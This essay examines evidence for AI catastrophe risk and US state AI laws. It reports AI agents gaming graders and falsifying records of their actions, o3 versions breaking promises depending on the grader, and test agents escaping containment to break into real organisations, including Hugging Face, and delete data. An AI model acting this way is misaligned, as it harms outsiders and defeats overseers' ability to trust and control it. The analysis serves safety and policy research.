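chance of catastrophe = chance of powerful AI × chance that powerful AI causes a catastrophe.

Suppose one hypothetical forecaster gives powerful AI a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2035 and a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 0.9 per cent. Another gives 20 and 30 per cent, for a total of 6 per cent. If powerful AI arrives by 2035, the first forecaster will have been far more accurate about capabilities. But the two forecasters' estimates of the remaining risk will then be 1 and 30 per cent, further apart than before, and the arrival of the technology will not show which is right.

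Capability forecasts still matter to people who dismissed the danger because powerful AI seemed far away. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance, and the experts 9 per cent, that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has long written about superintelligence, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. If the superforecasters' estimate of extinction was low partly because they expected slow progress, they should now raise it. How much they should raise it depends on the second factor, which the test scores don't measure.

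Better data on capabilities will not fill the gap in evidence about AI's harms. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked AI researchers what evidence would change their minds about automating their own work. They most often mentioned coding ability, and some suggested a large boost to researchers' productivity. Either would show that powerful AI was close, but not what it would do.

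Counting the harm that AI has already done doesn't solve the problem either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. Extrapolating from them would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that estimate would describe today's systems rather than the ones people fear. Tests of how models behave when they have the chance to deceive or disobey people are more relevant to the second factor, even if they involve no deaths.

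## AI safety tests and recorded incidents

By late 2026 AI safety researchers could offer governments evidence as well as forecasts. They had run experiments on when models deceive people, and companies had admitted that their models had broken into real organisations' computers. Whether this evidence supports warnings of catastrophe depends on how closely it resembles the harm they predict.

### What 383 papers were about

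In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed AI safety research published up to November 1, 2023. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that mentioned AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for some stage in a system's life, such as training or deletion. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 that cited the need for safe AI as a motivation and had lessons for more than one narrow application.

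They sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as an image classifier that fails because some of its training pictures are mislabelled. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers about existential risk. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, wrote that only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, while the others concerned engineering problems and cybersecurity. Roughly two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested a concrete way to reduce some risk.

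So most of this research concerned faults that engineers could already observe. But the result depends on what counts as AI safety, and the search word "robust" brings in much work on ordinary statistical reliability. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that their review left out most preprints and all discussion on forums such as LessWrong, where people worried about losing control of AI often publish first. The review is good evidence that the field is broader than its reputation, but work on making classifiers cope with bad labels does not make other people's predictions of human extinction more credible.

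### What passing or failing a capability test means

AI companies use *capability thresholds* to try to connect projected harms to present models. A company describes how a catastrophe might happen, picks an ability the catastrophe would require, and tests each new model for it. If the model has that ability, or the company cannot rule it out, the company is supposed to add safeguards or explain why the risk is still acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses thresholds for automating AI research and for helping to develop new biological and chemical weapons.

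Testing what models can do is an improvement on arguing about the probability of doom, because people who put that probability at 1 per cent and at 50 per cent can still agree on whether a model completed a research project. A model that lacks an ability also can't cause a harm that requires it, even if the model is misaligned.

Failing a test is weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability than it seems, though. Suppose a model fails all 38 tasks in a test, and the tasks are a random sample of those a dangerous project would involve. Its true success rate could be as high as 7.6 per cent, because at that rate it would fail all 38 about one time in 20. Someone making 100 independent attempts at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once. The testers may also have failed to bring out the model's best performance, or the model may have done badly on purpose.

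Passing a test shows only that a model has an ability, and tests stop being informative once models pass nearly all of them. In June METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it had seen the model make poor choices in an open-ended research task. Testing reduced how much METR had to extrapolate, but it still relied partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

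Anthropic had the same difficulty. According to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, so it called the risk "low" with less confidence than before. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the automated R&D section of Anthropic's previous report, from February, and expected the company to revise the public version. In November, after seeing extensive private data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If a well-informed reviewer can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company needs to decide in advance how to handle doubtful cases.

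A threshold also protects people only if the safeguards behind it work. According to the same blog, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed at the time, in one of the classifier programs that screen for dangerous chemical and biological requests.

### An experiment on pleasing the grader

Tests of ability don't show what a model will choose to do. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated *grader* scores a model's answers and the training strengthens whatever scored well. In 2022 and 2023 several researchers, including Richard Ngo and Joe Carlsmith, argued that this could produce *reward-seeking* models, which do what they predict the grader will score highly even when their developers want something else. The prediction is hard to test because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act the same as long as the grader rewards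 good behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They worked at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. Simply telling a model that its grader and its developers disagree works badly, since it may not believe the statement, or may recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers hope to see. Instead, they changed the model's beliefs by further training:

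1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty.
2. They generated a second set with these preferences reversed.
3. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
4. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

The documents never described how AI models behaved, because the copies might have imitated the description. The grader and the other party also needed opposite preferences, because in earlier trials with only one party, models had inferred that if one authority liked something, the others probably did too.

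The first experiments used harmless questions of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one training run, with documents that set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or some invented European regulations. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. The results changed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other. This is evidence that later versions had not merely absorbed the documents better, because that should have changed both sets of results.

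They then tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool that it needed to finish its work. The table shows how often each version broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When the documents favoured finishing, the odds of a broken promise were about twice as high for the early version and about 68 times as high for the late version. The 87 per cent is close to the late version's rate of broken promises before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents had not taught it to break promises. It mostly stopped doing so when it came to believe the grader wanted honesty, which suggests that its good behaviour depended on who was scoring it. A second task, in which the model could falsify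 reports, gave a similar result.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models they had deliberately trained to please one party. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They think this model's training had not fully worked, which is plausible, but they proposed that explanation after seeing the result. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, a non-profit, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, it was 15 points, compared with 2.

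The evidence for a trend comes from a single training run. These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the version the public used. Most of the tasks were short programming problems, and on two of the four main sets the increase was small and uncertain. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in ways that nobody checked. Højmark and colleagues warn that more capable models may detect changes to their beliefs, which would make the method unreliable for the models where it is most needed.

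Still, this is good component evidence, because researchers predicted an effect of training before anyone had measured it, and the experiment could have found no effect. It bears on one early step towards catastrophe. A model that breaks a promise about an editing tool might also resist human control, but the experiment didn't test that.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the same month, agents at OpenAI went much further to satisfy a grader. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own. It had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

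*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on why the agents acted as they did. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

The agents got into a real company's systems and took data. How much damage they did is less clear. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) explains that the agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the intrusion, the quality of the safeguards, and a related intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after the period under investigation.

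The agents most often attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool the scorer. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They had worked out how to produce the correct answers anyway, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would check whether they had obtained them legitimately. The investigators found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of transcripts, always in small, obvious trials, and thought the agents rarely meant to deceive people.

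This closely matches a prediction made in 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by Dario Amodei and others, warned of reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. It was one of the 11 papers from which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh traced citations. Højmark and colleagues had also written that a reward-seeker might eventually try to seize the reward process itself.

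The cooperation is harder to explain. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, which makes little sense for an agent pursuing only its own score. But the attack gives little direct support to the most frightening prediction, that AI systems will seek lasting power for their own purposes, because these agents were trying to pass a test.

The investigators acknowledge weaknesses in their work. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they disclosed any important removals. They also say that some of their drafting and editing choices were affected by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack, so a court may establish more about the safeguards.

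### Four break-ins by Claude models

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents on July 30, and the company disclosed a fourth in September. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

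| Model | Harm to outsiders | Anthropic's view of its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Dismissed strong evidence that the systems were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
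| An internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped on realising they were real | Misread the evidence in a way that favoured carrying on |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |

Anthropic first called these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list of complaints, which includes a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed the configuration error "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". In September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude said they were.

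Researchers restarted the models from points in the original records and edited the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 mostly carried on attacking when the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier part of the record were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Opus 4.7 responded better, attacking much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

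Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased, so that they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned exercise, coordinated with each other or tried to hide evidence. The recklessness fits another warning in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, about systems that damage their surroundings while pursuing a narrow objective. These findings do not support predictions of a model secretly working against its developers.

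Anthropic had not foreseen misbehaviour this serious from its tests before release. Afterwards it built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so their 30 per cent figure may exaggerate the danger. Anthropic has an interest in how people judge its models, but it has given METR wide access to investigate the incidents independently.

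### Precursors or ordinary security failures?

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that the Hugging Face breach was "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and draws the same lesson from Anthropic's incidents. This argument has considerable merit. The companies had told these models to hack something and had switched off safeguards that normally block hacking. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four of its incidents. A human security tester who received the wrong address might also attack the wrong company.

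But poor containment explains only how the models reached outside systems, not why they attacked them. If the configuration error were the whole explanation, a model should have stopped once it had good evidence that its targets were real. Opus 4.7 came fairly close to stopping when it had clues about authorisation, whereas Mythos 5 did not, so the Opus 4.7 incident looks more like a misunderstanding of the exercise's limits. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) accordingly attributes the incidents to both the company's security and its models' behaviour.

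A separate incident is also hard to attribute to a configuration error, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The three incidents that Anthropic found first involved 6 runs out of about 141,000, or one in 23,500. The two rates aren't comparable, because Anthropic's first search missed some tests with internet access and probably included many in which the model had no reason to go online. But they do show that people can learn little from a count of incidents unless they know how many opportunities the models had.

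These harms were observed, though modest, and they are fairly convincing precursors of worse damage by agents that will do almost anything to finish a task. More capable agents with the same faults could do more harm, whether or not machines develop ambitions. Calling the harms precursors of a permanent loss of human control also assumes that an agent bent on a high score would eventually try to control the people who set the scores. The Hugging Face attack will look like an early version of that to people who accept the assumption, and like the result of badly run hacking tests to people who don't.

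Future incidents could help settle this. If companies isolate their tests properly and models still behave recklessly in ordinary work, the security explanation will look much weaker. If the incidents stop, people will learn less, because isolating a model from the internet doesn't reveal whether it would misuse access. Simulated exercises are the obvious substitute, but the models may recognise them as simulations.

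### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It argued that the models probably lacked strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if the models did misbehave.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the dangers from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's assessment of the new rating in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in the alignment training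 and the safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

This was a fairly light review based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues say it did neither and that they changed none of their conclusions.

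Limited capability is probably the easiest of these reassurances to check, because testers can give a model hard tasks and see where it fails. It is also the one most certain to stop applying. Anthropic's report lists the possibility that dangerous abilities and tendencies will change suddenly as models grow, and by September the company was testing newer models than those it had rated. Until researchers have better evidence about how models behave when nobody is checking, estimating how long the risk will stay low requires forecasting how quickly the models will improve.

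## How lawmakers have judged unobserved AI harms

California's legislature first tried to regulate the most capable AI models in 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. No AI system had caused a disaster, so lawmakers had to decide how much regulation forecasts and early tests could justify. They passed a bill that could have stopped a company from releasing a model, and the governor vetoed it. A year later they passed a milder bill, which mostly requires companies to publish information, and he signed it.

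### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047. Fortune (2024) reported that developers of powerful models would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm, such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in property damage. They would also need a way to shut their models down and would have to submit them to outside testing. The strictest part of the bill would bar developers from releasing any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling such harm, though they could still train and evaluate it.

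The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection correctly stressed that the bill created no licensing system and did not ban models above a certain amount of computing power. But the bill would have made some releases illegal because of a kind of harm that had never happened. The Assembly passed it in August 2024 by 41 votes to 9.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, had already objected to the bill in a letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Lofgren wrote that the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, whereas discrimination and misinformation were already hurting people. She also objected that the science of testing was too immature. Developers had no standard evaluations for determining with confidence whether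 a model might cause a critical harm, and the bill tied their liability to guidance that did not yet exist.

The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because the models of 2024 could do little to help anyone kill large numbers of people. There would have been no mass casualties whether or not later models were going to be dangerous. The complaint about testing is harder to answer, because a company can't obey a rule against unreasonable risk if nobody knows how to measure the risk.

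Roll Call (2024) described the opponents of SB 1047 as an eclectic mix that included Google, Mozilla and eight Democrats from California's delegation in Congress. The R Street Institute's open letter, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, called the harms "entirely theoretical".

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, objecting mainly to which models it covered (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). It applied to the largest and most expensive models, even when people used them for basic tasks, but not to smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he insisted that regulation rest on "empirical evidence and science", and would not accept a solution that lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

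Newsom seems to have wanted forecasts that started from measurements. He was not asking Wiener to prove that harm had already occurred, since an analysis of a trajectory is a projection. Elsewhere in the message, however, he praised work on "demonstrable" and "known" risks, which is closer to Lofgren's position. In a statement from the California State Senate, Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis and said that some of the world's leading AI minds had crafted it. Their involvement shows that AI safety researchers had standing in Sacramento, but it does not provide the evidence Newsom wanted.

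### How much evidence a law should need

Many academics also wanted policy to rest on firmer evidence. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 others argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies, which presumably means ones that are costly or hard to reverse. The 16 included Arvind Narayanan, who had argued that estimates of extinction risk were too unreliable to guide governments.

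There is a good reason to link the standard of evidence to the cost of the policy. A precaution is worth its cost if

chance of the harm × share of that chance removed × size of the loss > cost of the precaution.

Suppose an AI accident would cost $1 billion, and consider two hypothetical policies. A disclosure rule would cost $5 million and make the accident 5 per cent less likely, so it would pay for itself if the chance of the accident is above 10 per cent. A ban on certain releases would cost $500 million and make the accident 80 per cent less likely, so it would pay for itself only if the chance is above 62.5 per cent. Someone who thinks the chance is about 20 per cent should therefore support the rule and oppose the ban, although the ban would prevent far more harm.

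The formula is much less helpful for human extinction. The loss is so large that even a tiny probability would justify almost any restriction, and there is no agreed way to estimate that probability.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence can stop governments from ever getting it. They distinguished substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient, for example, is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accepted that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but thought it was a reason to adopt process regulation, such as requiring companies to register models, report incidents and describe their risk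 assessments.

They also argued that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers study easily measured harms more than others, and technology companies employ or fund many of these researchers. Their sharpest complaint was that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* did not list the industry affiliations of five of its 17 authors. The article should have disclosed these ties, but they do not make its argument wrong.

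The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. A requirement to report incidents is hardly "highly committal", so the two views are compatible. However, Casper and colleagues understate the burden of process regulation when they call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", because the size of that risk depends on how many small firms have to comply.

### The tobacco and fossil-fuel parallels

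Casper and colleagues placed Lofgren's 2024 objections beside two older statements and invited readers to guess which was which. One was a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, and the other came from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against climate action. Lofgren, the doctor and Singer all asked for better evidence before the government acted. Casper and colleagues argue that industries facing regulation have often used such requests to delay it.

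By 1965 epidemiologists had studied thousands of deaths from lung cancer, and tobacco companies were disputing what caused them. Opponents of SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, were instead disputing whether a harm would ever occur. The dispute over fossil fuels is closer to the one over AI, since much of the damage still lay in the future when companies began to play it down. But scientists had already measured the carbon dioxide in the air and understood how it traps heat.

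The choice of parallels is also selective, because tobacco and fossil fuels are famous for warnings that turned out to be right. Someone who chose the swine flu programme of 1976 instead would have drawn the opposite lesson. The quotations can't settle the question either, because people who ask for more evidence sound much the same whether they are right or wrong. Singer, for example, was much closer to the truth than Carl Sagan about the smoke from Kuwait's oil wells.

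The parallels are more useful as a warning about evidence that companies keep private. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful but publicly denied it. AI companies have been far more willing to advertise the dangers of their products, but outsiders still depend on what they release, as METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring showed. That dependence supports mandatory disclosure whether the danger turns out to be large or small, even if AI companies aren't behaving like tobacco companies.

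### The evidence dilemma

In the month of the veto, Newsom asked the heads of three research institutions for advice on regulating AI. Bommasani was one of the two lead writers of their report, and four more of the 17 also worked on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argued that good policy should use modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as well as observed harms. It took no position on any particular bill.

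The term *evidence dilemma* comes from the first *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio and 95 other experts wrote for an international group of governments. If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in AI capabilities may leave them unprepared or even make the harm impossible to prevent. Evidence-gathering laws are an obvious response because they cost relatively little and should make the next decision easier, but they do not remove the dilemma, since a government can still learn of a danger too late.

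The California report also summarised how the international experts had sorted the risks:

- Evidence of harm was clear for scams, intimate images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable answers and violations of privacy.
- Evidence was growing but unclear for large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, published in February, made a similar distinction. It described scams and other criminal uses as well documented, though with little systematic data on how common they were. It also judged that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities needed for a loss of human control. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. AI-enabled hacking is now a documented harm, but a permanent loss of human control is still a projection.

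Bommasani and colleagues thought the evidence for the unclear group had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists. Google had found that one of its models passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a model because it could not rule out that they were needed. This was component evidence, much of it from the companies themselves. A model that answers virologists' questions well has one ability that could help someone make a biological weapon, but they would still need materials, equipment and practical skill.

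### The comparison with a nuclear weapon

Bommasani and colleagues argued that policy need not wait for observed harm, since nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon go off to know that it would do enormous damage. The history of the first bomb supports this. By 1945 physicists had measured how much energy a nucleus of uranium or plutonium releases when it splits, and how many neutrons it gives off to split others. Splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium-235 releases as much energy as roughly 20,000 tons of TNT. People already knew what ordinary explosives did to cities, so they could predict that the bomb would do terrible damage.

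Although the physicists understood the mechanism, they could not predict very well how strong the first explosion would be. Before the test in July 1945, scientists at Los Alamos bet on the yield, and their guesses ranged from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT. The actual yield was a little over 20,000 tons.

With AI, experts disagree about the mechanism of harm itself. There is no measured quantity comparable to the energy in a nucleus, so nobody can calculate how likely a given model is to escape human control. Some researchers expect reward-seeking to develop into attempts to seize power, while others expect better training to remove it. The report acknowledges that experts interpret the same partial evidence very differently, with some expecting societal-scale harm within months and others decades from now.

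The analogy fits some AI risks better than others. A dangerous virus can kill many people, so the dispute about biological weapons is mainly about how much a model would help someone make one. Researchers can test that by comparing people who use the model with people who don't. To assess the risk of losing control of AI, they also have to predict how a more capable model would behave.

The strategists' forecasts of how leaders would behave in a nuclear war are a better comparison for that part of the argument. A lawmaker convinced by the analogy should still ask whether a particular AI forecast resembles a calculation of a bomb's blast or a guess about how a war would unfold.

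### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

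- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The bill does not require that any of these harms have happened before. But its threshold is closer to the death toll of a plane crash than to human extinction, so legislators could support the bill without having any opinion about how likely AI is to cause extinction. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an earlier version that set the threshold at 100 people.

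The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and begins planning for a public computing cluster. Lofgren had supported both ideas when they appeared in SB 1047.

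The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called the bill "very light-touch". The bill sets no safety standard that a model must meet. A company must follow the framework it writes and publishes, which could in principle stop a release, but it can change the framework if it publishes a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to have these duties. Legislators had reduced the penalty from $10 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

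Lawmakers also narrowed the rules on reporting incidents, which may matter more. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not qualify on that ground. It might qualify under another category, such as the use of deception to subvert a developer's controls, but only if it also demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The legislature accepted projected harm as a reason to require risk assessments, but limited what the state would learn about the precursors that could show whether the projections were right.

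### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), and Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of that year. SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

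| Law | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Reasonable care, a means of shutdown, outside testing, no release at unreasonable risk | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Published framework and risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Takes effect in January 2027 |
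| Illinois SB 315 | Similar disclosure duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Lawmakers can also adjust the standard of evidence through a law's wording. When RAISE was still a bill, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* noted that the bill counted a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Under SB 53, the test is whether a risk is foreseeable and material. A disaster with a 2 per cent chance of happening may well be a foreseeable and material risk, but few people would call it probable.

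The three laws that passed mainly require disclosure and checking. They suggest that forecasts of catastrophe have persuaded lawmakers to make AI companies explain themselves, but not to let a state decide which models those companies may release. That is more than standing, because the companies have new legal duties, but much less than many AI safety researchers wanted.

The laws reflect politics as well as legislators' judgment of the evidence. The Assembly committee wrote that legislators had narrowed SB 53 to meet its opponents' concerns. Anthropic supported the bill, while several business groups opposed it or asked for changes. Legislators may have passed a weak law because they doubted the danger, or because they believed in it but could not get a stronger law past the industry and the governor. Illinois adopted audits after California had dropped the idea, though the basic uncertainty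 about catastrophe remained. This suggests that the limits on these laws are at least partly political.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an event that had already happened. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. It cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. Bommasani and colleagues had expected something like this, writing that courts tend to apply existing law when legislators have not made clear rules for a new technology. Their example was a graduate student whose computer worm infected 5 to 10 per cent of the machines on the internet in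 1988, and who was later convicted under a 1986 computer fraud law.

According to the complaint, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information, and that the company has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. OpenAI can contest all of this in court, but the dispute is now largely about logs, emails and company policies that a judge can order it to produce, whereas no similar records could have settled the argument about SB 1047.

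Bonta's lawyers dismiss talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and call the attack "entirely foreseeable", given how OpenAI ran its tests. This is close to the view that the incident was an ordinary containment failure, and it suits a lawsuit because it blames the company rather than the models. Yet in the complaint the lawyers also quote a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about an irreversible loss of control, and argue that better safeguards are needed to prevent worse incidents. The attack does not establish this larger risk, and the state probably doesn't need to prove it to win.

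In its complaint, the state points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which helps it argue that the company knew the danger. This could discourage companies from writing such warnings down. Casper and colleagues had noted that lawyers already advise firms to be careful about documenting hazards, because the documents can be used against them in court. Laws such as SB 53 may therefore matter more after the suit, since they require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments even when their lawyers would prefer that they didn't.

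## Why some forecasters shaped policy and others did not

Nuclear strategists and nuclear-winter modellers both reasoned about a war that nobody had fought. The American government gave the strategists contracts, jobs and a part in writing its doctrine. It held hearings on nuclear winter and paid for some research, but left its nuclear war plans largely unchanged.

The quality of the evidence does not explain this. The modellers could use measurements of soot and of the cooling after volcanic eruptions, while much of the strategists' advice depended on how Soviet leaders would think in a crisis. Other possible explanations are:

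- a sponsor who needs the advice;
- a remedy that suits the sponsor;
- access to secret or proprietary information;
- organised rival experts;
- a shock that seems to confirm the warning.

### A sponsor with a decision to make

RAND began as a military project at the end of the Second World War. The Air Force had to decide where to base its bombers whether or not anyone could predict a war, so even uncertain advice was useful to it. RAND's *Our History* credits its researchers with helping to protect the bombers against a surprise attack. *RAND Corporation*, published by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, says RAND's study of air bases helped turn American strategy towards a force that could strike back. Both accounts are friendly to RAND, and the Air Force was already moving in that direction, but they show that the strategists had a client for their advice.

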